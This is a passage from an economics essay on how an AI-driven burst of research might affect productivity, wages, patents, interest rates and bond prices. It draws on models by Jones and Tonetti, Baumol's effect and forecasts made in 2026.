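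In the earlier example of a tenfold burst, technology improves faster than that at first, so a company would wait a little over three years. If many companies did the same, they would invest least in using discoveries when discoveries were coming fastest. Competition would shorten the wait, since a company that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't. The problem is also smaller for things that are cheap to replace. Corn farmers bought new hybrid seed every spring, so they lost nothing by trying one variety this year and a better one the next.

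Delays matter even if no one chooses to wait. Suppose half of technological progress comes from discoveries that people can use after two years, such as software, and the other half from discoveries that take 15 years. The next table shows the same tenfold burst with these delays.

| Years after the jump | Discovered technology, relative to the old path | Technology in use, relative to the old path |
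|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 20 | 1.70 | 1.47 |
| 50 | 1.96 | 1.91 |

People eventually get nearly all the gain, but after ten years they have less than half of it. If AI also cut the long delay from 15 years to ten, technology in use would be about 61% ahead after twenty years instead of 47%. Faster approval and construction would therefore make the burst considerably more valuable.

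Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now learn less from one another, and work by the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates offers some support. They find that a slower spread of ideas from the most productive firms to the rest would fit other trends, such as rising market concentration and fewer new firms. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, cites their work and adds slower workforce growth and regulation that protects large companies as other possible drags on growth. If the slower spread of ideas is the main drag, more discoveries would mostly help the firms that already lead, and others would fall further behind.

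### Whether AI shows in American productivity

US output per hour of work outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, the latest quarter with figures, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Economists polled by Dow Jones Newswires had expected 2.9%, according to its *US-Produktivität wächst im 3Q viel stärker als erwartet* (2026). Output per hour measures labour productivity, which, unlike total factor productivity, also rises when workers get more equipment.

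Quarterly figures for U.S. labor productivity swing too much to reveal a trend. RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges Much More Than Expected In Q3* (2026) reported growth of 4.9% at the time for the third quarter of 2025. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, growth was 2.1%. It has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, but much of the period since 2019 came before companies used AI widely.

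Early in 2026, economists disagreed about how fast US productivity had grown in 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who helped develop the J-curve, estimated 2.7% and wrote that the economy was moving from an "investment phase into a harvest phase". The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* (2026) notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. An article in Mint (2026) put growth at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average. The official figure is now 2.3%, down from 3.2% in 2024, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

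The share of working hours that involve generative AI rose 1.6 percentage points, from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. Workplace studies find that AI makes people 15% to 30% more productive at the tasks where they use it. Mint's article multiplies the increase by this gain to get a rough estimate that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the year. According to the article, even this is too high, because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively.

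Other things could explain the rest of the growth. Jason Furman of Harvard estimates that about 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025 came from data centres and related investment, although his figure does not subtract imported chips. Tighter immigration policy also removed workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. Losing those workers raises average output per hour without making anyone more productive. In a survey that Mint cites, nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable effect of AI on labour productivity.

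The evidence so far favours the sceptics. Productivity growth slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025 and 2.1% over the latest year, while the share of American workers using generative AI at work rose from 31% in November 2024 to 41% a year later. The productivity gains Brynjolfsson expects could still come, but if they had already begun, growth should have risen.

The dispute is also almost entirely about AI as a tool for ordinary work, such as writing and coding. New drugs, materials and machines that AI helps to find would take much longer to affect productivity. A drug that entered its first human trial in 2025 and took the average time to reach approval would go on sale in about 2035.

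## Why the whole economy speeds up less than research does

Even after a discovery reaches its users, the economy as a whole gains less than the industries that the discovery improves. A country's total factor productivity growth is an average of the progress in every industry, weighted roughly by how much people spend on each. If a burst of research speeds up progress tenfold in chips and software but barely changes it in childcare and house building, total productivity growth rises only in proportion to the share of spending that goes to chips and software. That share tends to shrink as those industries improve.

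### Baumol's effect

The economist William Baumol described this shrinkage in the 1960s, and his best-known example is live music. Four musicians take about as long to play a Beethoven quartet now as they did two centuries ago. Factory workers produce far more per hour than they did then, and their wages have risen accordingly. Musicians could take other jobs, so concert halls have had to raise musicians' pay too, and concerts have become expensive compared with factory goods. People who still go to concerts spend a growing share of their income on them.

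Suppose an economy spends half its income on factory goods and half on care for children and the old. Output per factory worker doubles every ten years, while each carer still looks after the same number of people. If σ, which measures how easily people substitute one for the other, is 0.5, people buy more factory goods as prices fall but spend a smaller share of their income on them. The economy grows by about 3.5% a year at first. Fifty years later, factory goods take up only 15% of spending and the economy grows by about 1% a year, although factories are still improving as fast as before. With σ above 1, factory goods would eventually take up most spending, and growth would speed up.

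Computers have followed Baumol's pattern. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. But Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of American business income earned by computers and related technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The share fell because prices dropped faster than use grew.

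American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, as Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the rate for long. One reading is that such inventions kept growth from slowing, and that AI will do the same.

### What unlimited software would add

Jones's best-known example asks what would happen if software became infinitely good and free. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, and he finds that the economy would be only about 2% richer. The calculation uses the share of spending on the improved tasks, s, and holds everything else fixed:

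gain in output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s at 2% and σ at 0.5, output rises by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti consider a larger case, in which AI does all cognitive work with infinite productivity. They put that work at half of labour income, or a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, output then rises by 19%.

These gains are smaller than the ones Benjamin Jones's model gives for research because the formula leaves out the people whose work AI has taken over. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already doing them, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). The table shows both versions.

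| σ | Unlimited software, others' work fixed | Unlimited software, workers move | Unlimited cognitive work, others' work fixed | Unlimited cognitive work, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 8% | 238% | 406% |

Moving displaced workers to the remaining tasks adds little to output if AI takes over only software, but a great deal if it takes over much more of the economy. If AI took over tasks worth 95% of today's output, with σ at 0.3, output would rise 3.6-fold if none of those workers moved and 72-fold if all of them did. Programmers need time to retrain as electricians, so the early gains would be closer to the figures that assume nobody moves.

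The software example also counts only the work that software does now. It leaves out what the economy would gain if cheap software led companies to automate new tasks.

### Automation against Baumol's effect

Economies have so far escaped Baumol's effect by automating more tasks. In the growth model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, already automated tasks account for a shrinking share of income as they get cheaper, while each newly automated task adds to the machines' share. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, these two effects can balance. Growth is then steady, and the division of income between machines and people stays constant, much as it did through most of the twentieth century.

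Jones and Tonetti estimate how much past growth came from automation. They model the American economy as a fixed list of tasks, each done by people or machines, and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a person. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would have.

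To put numbers on this, Jones and Tonetti needed the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no statistical agency records. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 or more tasks that an industry has needed since at least 1950, then estimate how far machines had taken over each one by each decade. They call this step "heroic". By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

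The efficiency of labour grew by 2.3% a year over the period. As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on fewer of them, and at this σ that alone would raise labour's efficiency by 1.7% divided by 0.7, or 2.4% a year. That leaves about −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of growth combined. Total factor productivity still grew by 1.2% a year, so nearly all of that growth must have come from machines. Since machines' share of income averaged 35%, they must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

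Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. Machines would still have improved at the third of tasks they already did. But with no more tasks being automated, Baumol's effect would have reduced machines' share of income in 2023 to almost nothing, compared with the actual 42%, and 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened.

That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. With σ at 0.1 the loss is 57%, and with σ at 0.5 it is 134%, which means productivity would have fallen. If the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' lead over people could be as small as 0.1 points a year, and automation might explain almost none of the growth. The result has also changed over time. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, reports that automation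 explains about half of past growth. Their March draft, the source of the 87%, says on its first page that the numbers may change.

### Two futures

Jones and Tonetti use these estimates in a growth model with an idea production function. They set λ to 1 and β to 3, close to Bloom's 3.1. In the model, research is paid for out of total output and uses the same tasks as everything else, so automating ordinary work automates research too.

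In one scenario, where machines keep their historical lead over people, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. For the next 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3% to people forever.

In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth instead eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve.

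Later versions have raised these numbers. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the slow future passes through 2.3%, 2.6% and 3.0%, up from 2.2%, 2.5% and 2.9% in the March draft. The fast future changed more. A July post on the blog Bayesian Investor, which criticises the paper, discusses a version with 13% growth by 2040, even though σ is now 0.2.

The fast future starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the recent growth of American output per hour. The economy is not on that path yet, and joining it later would delay the date of infinite income. Jones and Tonetti regard the two futures as extremes and expect a mixture.

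Yet the slow future falls only just short of explosive growth. In the March draft's formula, growth becomes explosive once machines take over more than about 1.75% of the remaining tasks a year, and in the slow future they take over 1.7%. Growth there would still eventually reach 19% a year, but the economy would approach that rate extremely slowly. Growth this century therefore depends much more on how far automation exceeds the threshold than on whether it does.

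### How fast machines take over tasks

Critics of the paper therefore focus on how fast automation will happen. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Once none of the remaining weak links are human tasks, σ for human labour no longer matters, though energy and other physical limits would still slow growth. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they could hardly show a recent break in the trend.

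Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the model's structure. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, but companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the tasks holding them back. The model also leaves out AI systems that work as employees and multiply much faster than people do, and AI that improves itself. Coey grants that listing such extensions is far easier than building them into a working model.

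In Jones and Tonetti's equations, with σ at 0.3 and a constant division of income between machines and people, halving the share of tasks left to people raises income per person about 2.7-fold. If that share falls 1.7% a year, it halves in 41 years and income per person grows about 2.4% a year. If it halved in ten years, growth would be about 10% a year. For growth of 30% a year, machines would have to take over nearly a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year. In computers, the fastest industry in the data, they took over an average of 4.2% a year.

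Davidson and colleagues are closer to the critics, since they find that automation can overcome the bottlenecks if it spreads fast enough. In their scenario where output becomes infinite in six years, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other fields.

The critics are right that seventy years of history cannot rule out a much higher automation rate. AI differs from earlier machines because one system can learn many tasks, and it has progressed quickly on cognitive work. But a tenfold rise in the rate would have to cover the whole economy, including physical work. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a patient with dementia at night. For some of these tasks,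 customers and regulators would have to accept a robot even after it could do the work.

### Forecasts for the next twenty years

Daron Acemoglu of MIT made the best-known low estimate in 2024. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would profitably take over within ten years, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on each, about 14%, and got a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade. Aghion and Bunel used different inputs in the same calculation that year and got a gain about ten times as large. Acemoglu relied on studies of early chatbots and expected no large effect from faster science within the decade, so his figure is now mostly of historical interest. He did allow for the fact that evidence of cost savings comes mostly from tasks that are easy for AI, a problem Bazzichi and colleagues also stress.

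Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, proven forecasters and the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median respondent in every group expected substantial AI progress by 2030, but economic growth only slightly above the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically project for the medium run. Economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

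Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that even in the rapid scenario, economists expected total factor productivity growth to rise only from 1% a year to 2% by 2030 and 2.5% by 2050. Their median forecast for GDP growth in 2050 was 3.5%, compared with 5.3% from AI experts, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. The dispute therefore centres on Baumol's effect and σ, although respondents may not have thought of it in those terms.

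In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the think tank RAND, Sytsma (2025) simulates the economy from 2025 to 2045 in two scenarios. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work. In "Agent World", AI can replace workers and researchers and make copies of itself. On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster and its GDP in 2045 is about 3.6 times as large, but a few extreme simulations raise both averages. The median gap in growth is 2.6 points, which compounds over twenty years to an economy only about 1.7 times as large. The results depend most on how much computing power an AI worker needs and what share of output the economy invests in computing. Sytsma assumes that developers solve the safety problems and that the transition costs nothing, and describes the result as an upper bound.

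Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model goes further in explaining where automation comes from. In the model, companies invest in chips and software, the resulting computing power determines which tasks AI can do, and the extra output pays for more chips. The speed of automation depends on how much computing power the hardest tasks require, which nobody knows. Jones and Tonetti list GATE among the models in which growth can become explosive.

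The highest near-term figure comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the subject. A working paper from its research institute by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) includes a modest scenario, in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth, and an extreme one, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The growth in the extreme scenario is hard to reconcile with strong weak links. If cognitive work is a third of GDP and σ is 0.3, AI that did half of it infinitely well would raise output by about 30%, even if every displaced worker found equally productive work. That equals about two years of growth at 15%. Sustaining that rate would require a higher σ, a great deal of new investment, or automation that kept spreading.

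| Forecast | What it assumes about AI | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Takes over about 5% of tasks in ten years | Under 0.1 points a year added to productivity growth |
| Aghion and Bunel | The same method with larger inputs | 0.7 points a year added to productivity growth |
| Karger and colleagues, median | Substantial progress by 2030 | GDP grows 2.5% a year |
| Karger and colleagues, experts' rapid scenario | Surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks | GDP growth rises to about 4% a year |
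| Jones and Tonetti, slow future | Takes over remaining tasks at the historical rate | Income per person grows 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast future | Whole economy automates like the computer industry | Near 10% a year by 2040, infinite income before 2060 |
| Sytsma, Agent World | Replaces workers and researchers and copies itself | GDP grows 4% to 6% a year on average to 2045 |
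| Jones, Sacher and colleagues, extreme scenario | Does almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | GDP growth reaches 15% a year |

### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people pay for, so it could miss much of the benefit of a research burst, especially in medicine. If a cheap pill replaced an operation, spending on health would fall. Statisticians try to separate lower prices from lower output, but they mostly track treatment prices, not how long patients live. The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay suggests in the blog Conversable Economist (2026) that better health could matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on economic growth.

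A rough calculation shows why that is plausible. Economists infer from people's choices, such as the extra pay they want for dangerous jobs, that Americans value preventing one expected death at about $10 million. Jones uses that figure to argue for spending more on AI safety, but it applies to medicine too. A treatment that cut everyone's annual risk of dying by one in a thousand, about a ninth of the American death rate, would be worth $10,000 per person per year. That is more than a tenth of GDP per person, and not far below the 13% income gain by 2060 in Jones and Tonetti's slow future. GDP would count only what people paid for the treatment.

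People may also take some of the gains as free time. Working hours have tended to fall as countries have become richer, and a shorter working week lowers GDP even when people prefer it.

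## Wages, profits, investment and interest rates during a burst

A burst would change how income is distributed before it had much effect on total output. AI would make ideas and designs cheap, and income would shift to the people and companies that supply what AI cannot. In Jones's summary, bottlenecks earn high returns because they are scarce.

### Pay at the bottlenecks

This pattern is already visible in electricity. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand. Its auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed nearly two thirds of the 2025–26 cost to data centres. Most of the money went to existing plants, because new ones take more than a year to build.

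Skilled trades work similarly. An electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, so a sudden rise in demand mostly raises the pay of people who are already qualified. Regulators' time is also scarce, but their salaries don't rise with demand. The American drug regulator gives some companies vouchers that shorten a review by about four months. The companies can sell these vouchers, and buyers have typically paid $100 million or more. The seller keeps that money, and none of it pays for extra reviewers.

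Whether AI raises or lowers pay in a particular job depends on which tasks it leaves for people. Jones points out that there are more radiologists now, on higher pay, than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training them. Jones says this is because radiologists do more than read scans. If reading scans takes 75% of a radiologist's time and AI takes it over, each radiologist can see four times as many patients. If the fee per patient then falls by 60%, the radiologist earns 60% more. But if no extra patients come, hospitals need only a quarter as many radiologists. Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers, whose whole job AI may automate, leaving them nothing scarce to sell.

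### Researchers' pay

The table uses Benjamin Jones's task model to calculate how a burst would affect researchers' pay. It keeps his assumptions (σ at 0.5, a third of the budget going to machines that do half of all tasks) and holds the research budget and the number of researchers fixed.

| | Machines as good as now | Ten times as good | Infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep all their tasks | No change | +32% | +50% |
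| AI takes over half of people's tasks | −53% | +2% | +50% |

Researchers' pay rises as machines improve because the tasks left to people become the bottleneck and take up more of the research budget. Pay can rise by at most 50%, at which point researchers receive the whole budget. Researchers do worst if AI can do many of their tasks but does them no better than today's machines, because they then compete for fewer tasks and little else speeds up. Larger research budgets would improve every figure in the table.

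Evidence from past surges in research spending fits the idea that much of the money goes to scarce researchers. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that federal research spending raised scientists' wages, especially those of physicists and aeronautical engineers. He concluded that the usual estimates of what the spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. In the AI industry, even fairly junior economists can earn $300,000 a year or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Meet the world’s top AI-pilled economists*. Such salaries reflect a shortage of people who understand AI and are a poor guide to what chemists will earn once AI can do much of chemistry.

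### When products go out of date sooner

Faster invention also destroys profits, because each new product replaces an older one sooner. Suppose a drug or machine design earns $100 a year until something better replaces it. If there is a 5% chance of that each year, the expected life is 20 years. If the chance is 20%, the expected life is five. The value of the design today is:

value = yearly profit / (interest rate + yearly chance of replacement)

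At an interest rate of 3%, the value falls from $1,250 to about $435, a loss of 65%. The result hardly depends on assuming random replacement. A design that earned $100 a year for exactly 20 years would be worth about $1,490, and one that earned it for exactly five years about $460.

Much of what the owners lose goes to customers, who get a better product sooner, and to the inventor of the replacement. But that inventor faces the same loss, because the new product will also be out of date in five years. A burst could therefore be very good for buyers but disappointing for the companies that produce it.

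Investors have begun to price in this kind of loss. Early in 2026, shares in financial services, property brokers, freight logistics and data providers fell sharply on fears that AI would disrupt them (Robeco, *Divergent*, 2026). The American stock market crash of 1973–74 may be a precedent. *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) argues that share prices collapsed because investors realised that computers would favour new companies, most of which were not yet publicly traded. Shares fell furthest in the industries that later spent most on computers. The 1973 oil crisis is the obvious rival explanation, but it doesn't easily account for that pattern.

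### Patents on AI-made inventions

A patent lasts 20 years from filing, but few products in a fast burst would stay on the market that long. With a 20% yearly chance of replacement, about 1% of products would still be selling after 20 years, compared with 36% at a 5% chance. Longer patents, which Bazzichi and colleagues suggest as a way to encourage ambitious research, would therefore help patent owners very little. Broader patents would help them more because they also cover likely replacements, but that would block later inventors.

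It is also unclear who could own the patents. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, named his AI system as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light. An American appeals court ruled against him in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023, because the law in both countries requires a human inventor. In November 2025 the American patent office told applicants to treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person can patent an AI-assisted invention if they formed a definite idea of the complete invention.

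A scientist who typed one prompt and received a finished molecule would probably fail that test. But patent offices rarely investigate who thought of what, so the issue would mostly come up years later, when a rival tried to overturn a valuable patent in court.

An invention that nobody can patent is free for everyone to use, which helps other researchers but may leave nobody willing to pay for its development. A company that spends $2 billion on drug trials needs some protection from copies. American law already keeps copies of most new drugs off the market for at least five years, whether or not the drugs are patented. If drugs went out of date in five years anyway, that protection would be nearly as good as a patent.

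Evidence on whether patents block later work is mixed. In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, Galasso and Schankerman (2015) relied on the random assignment of judges to US patent appeals, since some judges are more likely than others to invalidate patents. When a court invalidated a patent, later patents cited it about 50% more often. The effect came mostly from computing, electronics and medical instruments, and from large companies' patents that had been holding back small firms. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) found that patenting human genes had no measurable effect on later research into them.

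These results are consistent if blocking depends on how many patents a product needs. A drug may need only a few, while a phone needs thousands. If a battery used 20 patented materials and processes and each owner charged 3% of its price, royalties would take 60% of the price. A flood of AI-made patents could make products in more industries depend on many patents, as phones do. It would also add to the work of a patent office that had more than 800,000 applications waiting for a first examination in early 2025.

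### Why investment might fall first

Short product lives also make companies more reluctant to build plants. If the interest rate is 3%, a plant that costs $1,000 and lasts 20 years on average has to earn $80 a year to be worth building. If it lasts only five years on average, it has to earn $230 a year. Companies already have a reason to wait when machines are improving fast, because next year's will be better.

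Helpman and Trajtenberg (1994) show in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* how a major invention could lower output without anyone choosing to wait. They study general purpose technologies, such as steam or electricity, which are useful across the economy but only alongside other inventions designed to work with them. When a new one arrives, almost none of these complements exist, so producers keep using the old technology. Inventing the complements becomes profitable and draws workers out of production, so output grows slowly or falls. Once enough complements exist, producers switch and output rises quickly, until the next general purpose technology starts the cycle again. In a follow-up, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, industries adopt the technology one after another, which produces a series of smaller two-phase cycles before growth becomes sustained.

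Aghion and Howitt objected in 1998 that research employs too few people to cause a large slump by drawing workers away from production. American R&D is about 3.5% of GDP, so even if it doubled entirely at the expense of other production, the output of everything else would fall by less than 4%. An AI burst weakens this effect further, since adding AI researchers doesn't require taking workers out of production.

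The effect so far looks like the opposite of a slump. Spending on data centres has boosted the American economy, and demand for chips has added to inflation, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* finds the same pattern in a standard model. In the model, when people learn that productivity will be much higher in a year, they immediately spend more, so output and prices rise before productivity does. A slump could still follow if the spending stopped before productivity rose, but its cause would differ from the one in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model.

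### The interest-rate rule

Faster growth should also raise interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Suppose someone is deciding whether to lend a dollar for a year. There are two reasons to want more than a dollar back. People prefer to have things sooner, which economists call impatience. And if consumption is growing, an extra dollar will matter less next year, when the lender is better off. How much less depends on γ: if consumption grows 1%, an extra dollar loses about γ% of its value to the lender. Lending is worthwhile only if the interest rate covers both:

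real interest rate = impatience + γ × consumption growth

With 1% impatience and γ = 1, if growth rises from 2% to 6% a year, the implied real interest rate rises from 3% to 7%. With γ = 2, it rises from 5% to 13%.

A higher rate reduces the value of everything that pays off later. At 7%, the design with a 20-year expected life is worth $833 instead of $1,250, and the one with a five-year life is worth $370 instead of $435. Lenders gain, while borrowers, including governments, lose. A country with debts equal to its GDP would eventually pay an extra 4% of GDP a year in interest. It could afford this if its own economy also sped up, but Silicon Continent's *r without g* warns that some countries could pay the higher rate because of AI growth elsewhere and get none of the growth.

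The timing of the rise depends on when people expect the growth. If they expect 6% growth to start in ten years, the rate on a ten-year loan stays at 3%, while the rate on a 30-year loan rises to about 5.7%, the average of the short-term rates expected over its life. Long-term interest rates should therefore rise years before a burst appears in the growth figures.

### Reading forecasts from bond prices

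Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use the rule to work out what investors expect of AI. Real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to raise world growth above 30% a year. They should also rise if investors expect AI to kill everyone, since people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. In their original post, earlier that year, they noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so either investors thought such AI was decades away or the market was badly wrong.

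Chow and colleagues also tested the link between growth and interest rates. Earlier studies, which had to guess how much inflation lenders expected, had found it to be weak. Their study used government bonds whose payments rise with prices, so the yield is already a real rate. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields were associated with faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They acknowledge that these periods overlap, so there are far fewer independent observations than data points. Surveys of expected inflation from 89 countries gave similar results.

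Low bond yields are good evidence that investors aren't confident of transformative AI, but only weak evidence that they dismiss it, because a bond's price is an average over possible futures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that by the time a 30-year bond pays out, its owner will be dead or so rich that the money is worthless. That should cut the bond's price by 10%, which adds only about 0.35 percentage points to its yearly yield. A 50% chance adds about 2.3 points.

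The rule itself is also open to doubt. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new things to buy, such as a treatment that adds ten years of healthy life, an extra dollar in 2045 might be worth more, and people would save for it. Uncertainty also encourages saving. With γ at 2, a standard deviation of 10% in yearly consumption growth lowers the interest rate by about three percentage points.

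Interest rates also depend on who gets the growth. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households will control AI labour in proportion to their wealth when it arrives. Households therefore race to accumulate wealth, and in the baseline scenarios one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the race. A second paper by Maresca, as summarised by Blockworks, finds the opposite. Workers who expect to lose their wages and can't invest in risky assets save heavily in safe ones, and the safe rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The two papers differ mainly in what households can buy, so access to the stock market can reverse the prediction that faster growth raises interest rates.

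### What happens when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how US government bond yields moved around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. To separate good news from bad, they checked whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later around each release. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the date forward but showed no clear change after the other 13.

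Under the simple rule, yields should rise when investors expect faster growth, but they fell after AI releases. Taken literally, with γ at 2, the rule implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. It would be odd for faster AI progress to make investors expect less growth. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests instead that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances and so makes its bonds safer. The gains could also go mainly to rich households, who save more of their income and push yields down. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, reports another puzzle: yields fall when companies release closed models and rise when they release models that anyone can download.

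Thirty events is a small sample, and AI companies may time releases around other news. Andrews and Farboodi tested for this in several ways, and the falls around good news mostly remained. So the releases probably move bond prices, but nobody yet knows what belief the movement reflects.

### Interest rates and share prices in late 2026

Real interest rates have risen a great deal. In November 2026 the American government sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at auction since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026). *US-Anleihen* (2026) reports that on 23 November the real yield was 2.78% for ten years, about a percentage point higher than a year before, and 3.19% for 30 years. Those two yields imply a real rate of about 3.4% from 2036 to 2056. With 1% impatience and γ = 1, that rate corresponds to consumption growth of 2.4% a year, which is too slow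 to count as a burst.

Most of the rise in yields probably has little to do with expected growth. The ordinary ten-year yield, which includes expected inflation, went from 3.96% the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February to 5.36% in October. *AI gloom revives the spectre of stagflation* (2026) attributes the increase to energy prices, government deficits and the AI boom. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, study a longer rise, of about one percentage point since 2020, in the natural rate, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. They added up its movements in the three days around each piece of news and found that it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases. News about government budgets explains about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

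Borrowing to fund AI may also push interest rates up. By October 2026, companies with good credit ratings, led by the big technology firms, had sold about $1.7 trillion of bonds that year, 29% more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, argues that American saving and investment figures point overwhelmingly to the budget deficit as the cause of higher yields. He noted that long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell in early November, although investors should then have expected less borrowing for data centres. In October, however, ten-year yields fell by 0.17 percentage points in a week when the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index lost 5.5%. Investors buy government bonds when shares fall for almost any reason, so neither week settles whether AI borrowing is raising yields.

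Policymakers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised his estimate of the long-run rate because of higher productivity. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, thinks AI will hold inflation down, which would allow lower rates. Robeco cites a February 2026 poll by the University of Chicago's Clark Center in which nearly 60% of economists expected a negligible effect.

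Share prices are even harder to interpret. In the simplest formula, a share is worth its yearly payout divided by the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate of payouts. With γ = 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 6% also raises the interest rate by four percentage points, so the gap stays at 1% and the share price doesn't change. With γ = 2, the gap widens from 3% to 7% and the price falls by more than half. High prices for AI companies show that investors expect those companies to earn a lot, possibly at the expense of others, but not whether they expect the whole economy to speed up. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement around AI releases in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia.

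## How a burst would change leads between countries

A burst that starts in one country before it reaches the others would turn a short head start into a large gap. If two countries follow the same path four months apart, the follower lacks the progress the leader made in its latest four months. At ten times the normal pace, that is 40 months of normal progress.

Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that the best models anyone can download lag the best closed models by about four months. Many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so the estimate is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries in AI.

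### What a four-month lead is worth

If the burst fades, the gap is 40 months only at the start. In the worked example of a tenfold jump, a four-month delay leaves the follower about 18 months of normal progress behind after five years and about 12 months behind after ten.

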